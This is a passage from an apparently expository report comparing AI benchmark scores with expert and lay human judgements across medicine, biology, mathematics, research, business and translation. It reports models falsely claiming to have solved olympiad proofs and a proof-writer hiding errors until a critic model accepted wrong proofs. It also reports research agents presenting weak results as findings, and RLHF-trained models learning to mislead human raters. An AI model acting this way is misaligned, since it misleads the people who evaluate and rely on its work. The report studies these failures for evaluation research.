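The researchers then tested whether cheaper evaluations would have predicted this. They gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions from a collection called MedQA. The exam scores were mostly much higher than the participants' success rates and did not predict where people would fail. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, which was closer to the participants' rate but still nearly twice as high. A simulated patient tends to describe its symptoms fully and understand the reply,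 so it avoids many of the mistakes real people make.

Expert evaluation might also have failed to predict the trial's results. A physician grading GPT-4o's own answers to the stories would probably have agreed that most were right. But the trial measured what the public did with the advice, which neither an exam nor a physician reading the answers measures. Predicting how useful a medical chatbot will be to patients therefore requires data from patients in the calibration set. The trial provides little evidence about ranking, because it compared only three models, all now old.

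*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models, eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in psychiatric consultations with simulated patients. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees averaged 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialized medical models, and the experts averaged 37 points higher than Baichuan-M2.

Subjective ratings of the consultations were more mixed. The best of the 12 models on each scale scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigor (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96). The experts scored higher for interviewing and slightly higher for their notes. Picking the best model on each scale favors the models somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a lead of almost a full point on empathy. Depending on the type of score, an evaluator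 could conclude that clinicians are far ahead or that models have partly overtaken them, and only tests with real patients could show which is closer to the truth.

### Biology

By 2025, models were beating specialists on written biology tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues gave expert virologists questions from their own specialties. The experts, who could use the internet, got 22.1% right, and OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8%. From these scores, one might reasonably have expected o3 to help beginners a lot in a laboratory.

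*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3. Participants worked on a set of laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance, and assessors who did not know who had used a model judged the results.

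Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. So the models may well have helped, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

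Like the benchmarks, expert forecasts were a poor guide to how beginners would do. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated success, predicting rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability, as in the medical trial.

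The contrast between the two multipliers suggests that the benchmarks predicted performance reasonably well when the work resembled a benchmark, though a multiplier for accuracy on questions isn't strictly comparable to one for success in a laboratory. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the only laboratory task that enough people completed to check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial provides no ranking to compare with the benchmark's.

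### Answers and proofs in mathematics

A mathematician can grade a model's proof directly, but most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. By early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors on the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. A model can reach the right number by noticing a pattern in small cases, and no one checks whether the pattern always holds.

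In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts graded every solution. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models averaged two points or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

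Three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, so their training data could have included solutions, and even these low scores may be too high. But the olympiad is harder than the AIME, and some of the drop is due to the harder problems rather than the need for a proof.

IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind built around the International Mathematical Olympiad, makes it possible to compare rankings. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on 400 problems with short answers and had experts grade their proofs for 60 others. Thirteen models have both scores. These are the eight that got more than 60% of the short answers right, with their expert scores on the 30 hardest proof problems:

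| Model | Short answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Across all 13 models, short-answer and proof scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.83, so the short answers rank the models fairly well on proofs. For the eight models in the table, the correlation drops to about 0.55, as expected when models are more alike. DeepSeek R1 and o3 have almost the same short-answer score, but o3 earned five times as many points for its proofs, a gap that short-answer scores alone could not have predicted.

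The proof problems were also harder on average than the short-answer ones, so grading alone can't explain the difference in scores. Google used IMO-Bench while developing the model in the last row, which may have raised that model's scores.

### Grading proofs automatically

A language model that could grade proofs as well as a mathematician would remove the need to predict proof scores from short answers. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, badly inflated the scores. The experts gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 points out of 42, compared with the 19.5 that o3-mini gave itself.

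The graders inflated some models' grades more than others', so a uniform correction would not fix them. Across the 11 models, o3-mini's grades had a Pearson correlation of about 0.2 with the experts' grades, and Claude 3.7's about 0.3. The third grader, o4-mini, reached about 0.65 but gave OpenAI's models 41% more points than it should have relative to the other models.

The grader in IMO-Bench did much better. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and also sees a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, its average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier proof problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. The grader was newer, the models differed more in ability, and each average covered 30 problems instead of six, any of which could explain the improvement. On 170 of Google's internal systems, which were probably more alike, the correlation was 0.87.

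The grader was less reliable on individual proofs, where it sometimes missed a basic logical error or marked down a correct but unusual argument. Luong and colleagues also had models sort proofs into four grades without a reference solution, as they would have to for an open problem. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right grade 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Grading also becomes harder when a model revises its proof to pass the grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier system in which one copy of a model wrote proofs and another criticized them until it accepted them. On 28 of the 30 hardest IMO-Bench problems, the critic gave the final proof full marks five times in a row, but most of those proofs were completely wrong. The writer had removed or hidden the errors that the critic could find.

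Dang and colleagues built a system that takes doubtful steps out of a proof and tries to prove or disprove them separately. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% on the harder proof problems, as graded automatically, for about $9 a problem. Experts had graded earlier runs with two older Gemini models without seeing the automatic grades. Their grades mostly agreed with the automatic ones, which makes the newer score more believable.

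In September 2025, about five months earlier, GPT-5 had earned 20.0% on the same problems. The 2025 results are therefore out of date on whether models can write olympiad proofs, but they still show that models with high final-answer scores didn't necessarily write good proofs at the time. The same may be true of harder mathematics now.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Researchers now use models on unsolved problems, where few people can grade the results. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

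Using Lean can avoid most of this work. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A persuasive style can't hide a gap, and the proof's length and author don't matter.

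The kernel checks only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the person writing it in Lean forgets the condition "greater than n", the statement becomes trivially true, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the conjecture had been proved.

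Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula can look exactly like the one in a textbook and mean something else. An expert therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, but can leave checking the proof to the computer.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, gives an idea of how much reading this saves. It announced progress on ten long-standing problems. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, notes that someone checking the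 translation has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages. The release's records listed it as reviewed by AI agents, and peer review had not begun.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI had warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check one manuscript, checking them all would take 14,440 hours, more than seven times as long as grading one model on GDPval. Reading the statements in the manuscripts with Lean proofs would take a small fraction of that time.

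Lean can't show whether a result is new, interesting or useful, so an evaluator who cares about those things still needs mathematicians. A list of successes also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried before the August release. To turn Lean into a benchmark, someone would have to choose the problems and check their formal statements in advance, then report every failure.

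### Research papers

AI research benchmarks often measure how much a model can improve a given metric, such as another model's training speed, and models have beaten human experts on some of these tasks. A researcher also has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach isn't working.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to have the right experts judge this. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent, a program that lets a model work by itself with software tools. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The authors of the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission:

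| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They also stopped with more than half of the money for model use unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions with different software and failed in similar ways.

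The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they complained about basic faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents would fail or which model is the best researcher.

The AI reviewers in this study raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents had to send their drafts to these reviewers, and in dozens of rounds the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A developer would have overestimated the agents by relying on their success at engineering tasks, but would have come much closer to the experts' opinion by reading the AI reviews.

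### Business decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had business experts grade six models' answers to 413 questions about management decisions in Europe. The 47 experts wrote the questions from cases they knew and gave each question a checklist of points a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the grading would cost over $400,000, or about $69,000 per model.

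A model "solved" a question if its answer scored at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and covered at least 60% of the checklist. The researchers also had another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the answers:

| Model | Solved, according to experts | Quality, experts | Quality, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
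| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

An AI grader ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the differences between them, and Arnal and colleagues conclude that it can't replace human evaluation. They do not compare the experts' ranking with public benchmarks, so their study can't show whether benchmarks would have predicted it.

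That conclusion seems too strong for model averages. Moving each AI grade about 40% closer to the average of 3.65 brings all six predictions within about 0.1 points of the experts' scores. This correction was tested on the same six models used to choose it, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate on a seventh. Older metrics would not have been enough. BLEU, a word-matching score from translation research, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on a sample of 32 questions, but the experts ranked it third.

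The solve rates are low partly because the questions are harder for models than ordinary business questions would be. The question writers revised each one until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, covered no more than 60% of its checklist. Human answers solved 92.4% of a smaller set of 33 questions, but the people who wrote those answers had also written the questions and helped set the checklists, which made the checklists easier for them to cover.

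### The pattern and its limits

In most of these fields, relying on the benchmark alone would have led people to overestimate the models. The error was large where the benchmark left out a later part of the work, such as talking to a patient or persuading a maintainer to accept a change. Rankings were more reliable in the two fields with enough expert scores to check them, olympiad mathematics and business decisions, though in mathematics the agreement was weaker among the leading models. Only the software study looked for a trend, and its evidence for one was weak.

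This pattern is encouraging for prediction because a calibration set can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Correcting a difference like the one between DeepSeek R1 and o3 would require the formula to include another benchmark that detects it.

These cases are also a biased sample. METR chose to study maintainers because it already had reason to doubt that passing tests meant a change was usable, and Petrov and colleagues chose proofs because contests graded only on final answers don't penalize faulty reasoning. Researchers who expect a benchmark to agree with experts have less reason to pay for thousands of expert hours to confirm it. The cases therefore show that large errors happen, but not how common they are. To estimate that, someone would have to pick benchmarks at random and pay experts to check each one.

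## How far human judgement is a gold standard

When a benchmark and a panel of experts disagree about a model, researchers usually blame the benchmark, but whether that is fair depends on what they asked the experts.

### Preference and correctness

If the question is which of two birthday poems people like better, their preferences are the standard. A proxy that predicts a different choice is wrong, even if readers picked the sillier poem. The evaluation can still mislead if readers click carelessly or differ from the people who will use the model. Using more readers and choosing them more carefully would reduce both problems.

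The right dose of a drug doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a physician who checks the dose in a model's reply is usually more reliable than a layperson but can still be wrong. Adding more physicians won't help if they all learned the same outdated dose. Experts are also inconsistent. In METR's software study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted.

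Measuring preferences requires human evaluation, because the target is what people prefer. Correctness can also be checked in other ways, such as with software tests, laboratory results and Lean proofs, and these are sometimes more accurate than human judgement.

Many evaluations mix the two. A GDPval grader who compares two legal memos may weigh both the law and the prose, and the verdict doesn't show how much each counted. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gives another example in the Hindustan Times of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. A reviewer who checks the facts passes the answer, while one who asks whether a citizen could act on it does not. Averaging their verdicts answers neither question, and a formula fitted to such averages will predict the same mixture of accuracy and usefulness.

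### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Even when human ratings measure the right thing, they contain noise, which limits how well any proxy can appear to do. Let T be the average rating that an unlimited pool of similar raters would give an output, and let X be the rating that a few of them actually gave. The reliability of the ratings, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in T:

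ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the raters' random errors are unrelated to T and to the predictor P, then

corr(P, X) = corr(P, T) × √ρ

The correlation between P and T can't exceed 1, so the correlation between P and the observed ratings can't exceed √ρ. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is about 0.89 when the reliability ρ is 0.8. A grader that has a correlation of 0.80 with such ratings has an estimated correlation of 0.80/0.89, or about 0.89, with what the whole pool would say.

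Researchers can estimate reliability by having two people rate the same outputs. The correlation between them is ρ₁, the reliability of one rating, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing for language models, used this formula to decide how many raters to hire. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of only 0.39. The formula then gives:

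| Ratings per drawing | Reliability | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

A perfect predictor of creativity would look mediocre if researchers compared it with one person's ratings.

For model-level prediction, each rating is an average over many outputs, so reliability is usually high, but it falls when the models are close in quality. Suppose each measured average has a standard error of 0.1 points. If the true ratings of a broad group of models have a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability is 0.96. Among leading models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.1, reliability is 0.5, and the ceiling on a benchmark's correlation with the measured ratings drops to 0.71. Noise in the human ratings may therefore explain part of a benchmark's poor correlation with them among the best models.

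The ceiling is on agreement with the pool of raters, who may all be wrong. If everyone in the pool gives extra points for confident prose, that habit is part of T and raises reliability. Researchers also can't calculate the ceiling without knowing how well the raters agreed. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation, more than half of which did not report rater agreement.

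### How many raters an item needs

Researchers often collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority verdict. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, tested this practice. The researchers simulated human ratings that resembled those in real datasets, along with responses from two models, A and B. A's responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while B's included some random noise. The researchers then varied the number of items and raters per item to see which combinations would show that A was better.

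The answer depended on what "better" meant. One measure, accuracy, asks only whether the model's most common response matches the human majority. Another, total variation, compares the whole spread of responses, so it distinguishes a comment that 51% of people find toxic from one that 95% do. With 30% noise in model B, these were the smallest successful budgets:

| Dataset | Ratings needed to compare majorities | Ratings needed to compare the whole spread |
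|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 rater per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |

Google's summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), recommends more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, and more items to match the majority. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* simplifies this somewhat, listing among its key points that reliable benchmarks need at least ten raters.

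The large numbers in the last column also need some caution. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, an evaluation would cover only about eight comments. That is enough in a simulation that draws every comment from one simple distribution, but eight real comments could not cover the slang, topics and targets that a moderation system has to handle. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the lowest p-values, five to seven raters per item worked best for these three datasets. They have not tested their advice on newly collected ratings because, they say, that would exceed their laboratory's budget.

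Translation researchers recommended the opposite for their own work. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that system rankings were more stable when one rater scored each document than when two raters scored each of half as many documents. This is consistent with the simulated results for majorities and with the earlier calculation that a fixed budget is best spent on new pairs when only the average matters.

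Raters' personal habits also affect how many raters each item needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes simulations that preserved each rater's habits across items, so that a harsh rater stayed harsh. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure on the chatbot safety data. No single number suits every evaluation, and having many raters per item is most useful when the goal is to measure their disagreement.

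### Crowd workers and professionals

More raters can't make up for knowledge the raters lack. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system's Chinese–English news translations were as good as professional ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues) reassessed the claim and attributed it to weak evaluation design. The professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations, and the verdict depended on who the raters were and whether they saw the surrounding text.

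The largest comparison of raters is *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). It used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from the 2020 WMT competition, including two or three sets by human translators. Professional translators marked the errors in context, while other professionals and crowd workers with no particular training rated the same translations on a seven-point scale.

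The published averages make it possible to calculate how closely each ranking followed the one from error marking:

| Source of the ranking | Spearman correlation, Chinese–English | Spearman correlation, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT scores | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Crowd workers, seven-point scale | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Both groups used the same seven-point scale, so the rating method can't explain why the professionals came so much closer. The official Chinese–English scores ranked a human translation below all eight machines, but error marking ranked it above them, with 3.62 error points per segment compared with 5.03 for the best machine.

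Besides having more expertise, the professionals gave three ratings per segment, while the crowd workers gave one. The official English–German raters were researchers and translators, yet their ranking was further from the error marking than the crowd workers' was. They rated fewer than half of the segments, and they rated different documents for different systems. Money spent on expert raters can be wasted if too few ratings are collected.

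Freitag and colleagues also found that most automatic metrics agreed with the expert ranking more closely than the official human scores did. Using the official scores as the gold standard would have penalised the better metrics for agreeing with the experts.

WMT now judges automatic metrics against expert error marking, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). But *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) got inconsistent rankings of the same systems when it compared two expert protocols used at WMT with RATE, a more detailed one that Popov and colleagues also used. Its raters also found machine translations more accurate than the human reference. Human translation's 2020 lead over machine translation is therefore out of date, but the lesson about choosing raters still holds.

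### Which judges the automatic graders resemble

An automatic grader may agree with untrained raters because its scores depend on the same superficial features as theirs. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. Eleven language models then judged the same items, usually with the same instructions.

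On graded scales, GPT-4o did best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.50. On yes-or-no and other categorical judgements, its average Cohen's kappa was 0.28. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The results ranged from 0.84 on judging which reply follows an instruction to about zero on medical safety.

All 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded scales. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this explanation speculative. The two groups mostly judged different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder to judge. Both groups rated one set of chatbot conversations, although those judgements were categorical. GPT-4o's agreement there was nearly the same with experts (kappa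 of −0.20) as with non-experts (−0.22).

The models also agreed with people less on machine-written text, which is most of what evaluators need to grade, than on human-written text. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about today's graders. Bavaresco and colleagues also give a warning that depends less on which models were tested. People and models may agree because they share a bias, so evaluators sometimes have to check the people as well.

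### Length, style and confidence

*Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Arena's operators Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, examined one such bias in Arena's votes. They added each reply's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists to the Bradley–Terry model. Length had by far the largest effect on votes. Adjusting for style lowered GPT-4o mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Whether that adjustment improves the ranking depends on what the ranking is for. If people like longer replies, a ranking of what people like should reflect that. The adjustment can also penalize a model whose replies are longer because they contain more useful material. But a buyer who reads an Arena rating as evidence of accuracy needs to know how much of the rating comes from length. Some users also dislike long replies, as the complaints about the voice assistants described earlier show.

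A confident tone can bias even judgements about facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowd workers to look for errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers.

Help from a model can also bias the people whose labels are used to judge it. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowd workers labelled texts with or without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident and shift their labels towards the AI's answers. When the researchers tested the same model against those labels, which partly reflected its own answers, its score went up.

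### Selective testing on Arena

Companies can also test private variants of their models on Arena and choose which human verdicts the public sees. Singh and colleagues counted these variants and analysed two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the voting data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer can learn from this data what voters ask and which replies they choose.

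"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on the automatically graded Arena-Hard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The test's prompts come from Arena, but the result doesn't establish that human voters would have seen as large an improvement. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

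Arena's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. They said that every company may submit models for testing, so it isn't unfair if some submit more, and that they publish scores only for the version a company releases.

If 27 variants are equally good and each private score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring variant will appear about 10 points better than it is. Fresh votes after release would remove that advantage, but not the benefit of choosing a variant that really suits voters best. That benefit is legitimate on a leaderboard of preferences, though it may have little to do with how well the model does anything else.

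The operators' point about released versions also had an exception. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Arena. Meta's public release later ranked around 32nd. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules. Anyone who had used Arena ratings to calibrate a benchmark formula would have paired the experimental version's rating with the public version's benchmark scores.

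### Training on approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, and training favors the kind of reply they chose. If convincing people is easier than being right, a model may learn to convince them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming tasks. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. People with more time or training might have caught more of the errors, but many commercial raters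 also work quickly.

When a benchmark and human ratings disagree, the ratings may be at fault. For example, a model might get 60% of questions right, with raters approving 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 70%. If training makes the wrong answers so persuasive that raters approve 65% of them, approval rises to 80% even though the model still gets 60% of questions right. Its score on a benchmark with stored answers would correctly stay the same, but in a correlation study that would count as the benchmark's failure.

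### Do metrics now match the experts?

The boldest challenge to human evaluation comes from translation, where some metrics now agree with an expert as well as another expert does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, took WMT data in which separate groups of people had rated the same translations. They used one group's error marking as the standard and scored both the other groups and the automatic metrics against it. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, the measure of agreement about system rankings described earlier, as a percentage:

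| Test | Best human group | A leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 |

Human raters clearly outperformed the metrics on the 2020 tests, but the best metrics matched or outperformed them on the later ones. For ranking ordinary translation systems on ordinary texts, this is strong evidence that a metric can replace a second group of raters.

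Proietti and colleagues still think it is too early to claim parity. The only human group in the 2024 comparison used a quicker method than the group that set the standard. The 2023 English–German comparison used 145 segments, and most of its human groups fell into the same statistical cluster as BLEU, which suggests that their ratings were poor. The texts may also have been too easy. A control metric that scored translations only on fluency, not meaning, did as well as one of the human groups.

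A metric can also score higher by imitating particular raters. If it has learned that they are strict about commas, its ratings will agree with theirs more than those of an equally good translator who doesn't care about commas. This raises its score without making it better at judging translations.

Matching one expert is also a modest achievement when experts are noisy. If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, then each expert has a correlation of about 0.71 with the pool's consensus. A metric that is equally close to the consensus will do as well as the second expert. But the average of three experts has a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus, so a metric can match one expert and still be much further from the consensus than a small panel.

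When the human work is more careful, experts can again outperform automatic graders. Using the English–Russian translations described earlier, Popov and colleagues measured how often an evaluator picked the better of two translations, with professional error marking as the reference. A human expert was right 75.3% of the time, and four automatic graders were right between 59.3% and 63.0% of the time. This doesn't contradict the table, because the study compared single passages rather than whole systems. But a metric that ranks systems as well as an expert may still be unfit to check a particular translation.

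### Validating a proxy without trusting every rater

Proietti and colleagues could reach their result only because people had rated the same translations several times. Defenders of human evaluation therefore argue that validating any proxy requires some trusted human judgement.

Asking more language models doesn't get around this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human annotations each. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and their agreement may simply reflect a shared misunderstanding. If the errors of every pair of judges are equally correlated, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two.

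Expert ratings need not be the final authority on correctness, because a proof checker or a patient's recovery can show that the experts were wrong. But people still had to decide that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant, or that recovery was the outcome to measure. Preference has no such outside check, so evaluators have to keep asking people.

People can also record their judgement once in a form that a computer can reuse. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading systems struggle to translate. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Several systems used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the record shows that they are men. The contributor wrote a rule that rejects that word, and a language model uses the rule to check new translations.

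A model that overlooks the nurses' sex when translating may overlook it again when grading, unless the rule specifies what to check. The contributor needed expert Czech to see the problem, but a model can apply the rule with much less. A second contributor reviews each example, so the standard doesn't rest on one person's opinion.

Such rules catch only the failures that the people who wrote them thought of, and Zouhar and colleagues say the rules do not estimate how good a typical translation is. A translation could get the nurses right but still get the record wrong. To find out how often that happens, someone who knows both languages would still have to read a sample of the translations that passed.

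## Using automatic scores to reduce expert labels

An evaluator with a small budget for experts can combine their scores with those of an automatic grader. The grader scores every output, and experts also score, or label, a small random sample. The evaluator compares the two sets of scores on that sample to estimate the grader's average error, then corrects the grader's overall average by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had applied an essentially equivalent method to language tasks in 2018.

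### Correcting the grader's average

Suppose a model has written 1,005 replies to medical questions, and an evaluator wants to know the average score from 0 to 10 that a physician would give them. An automatic grader scores them all. The physician labels five, picked at random:

| Reply | Grader's score | Physician's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
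| Average | 7.8 | 6.0 |

The grader scores these replies 1.8 points too high. Its average score for the other 1,000 is 7.3, so subtracting 1.8 gives an estimate of 5.5.

That is lower than the physician's own average of 6.0 because the five labelled replies were probably better than the rest, judging by the grader's scores. The general formula is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄ᵣ − F̄ₗ)

Ȳ is the average expert label, F̄ₗ is the grader's average on the labelled outputs, and F̄ᵣ is its average on the rest. The weight λ sets how much the grader counts. The estimate is 5.5 with λ = 1 and 6.0 with λ = 0, which is the physician's average alone. The best λ is close to the slope of the line that predicts expert labels from automatic scores. Here the slope is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 5.63, but five points are too few to estimate the slope reliably.

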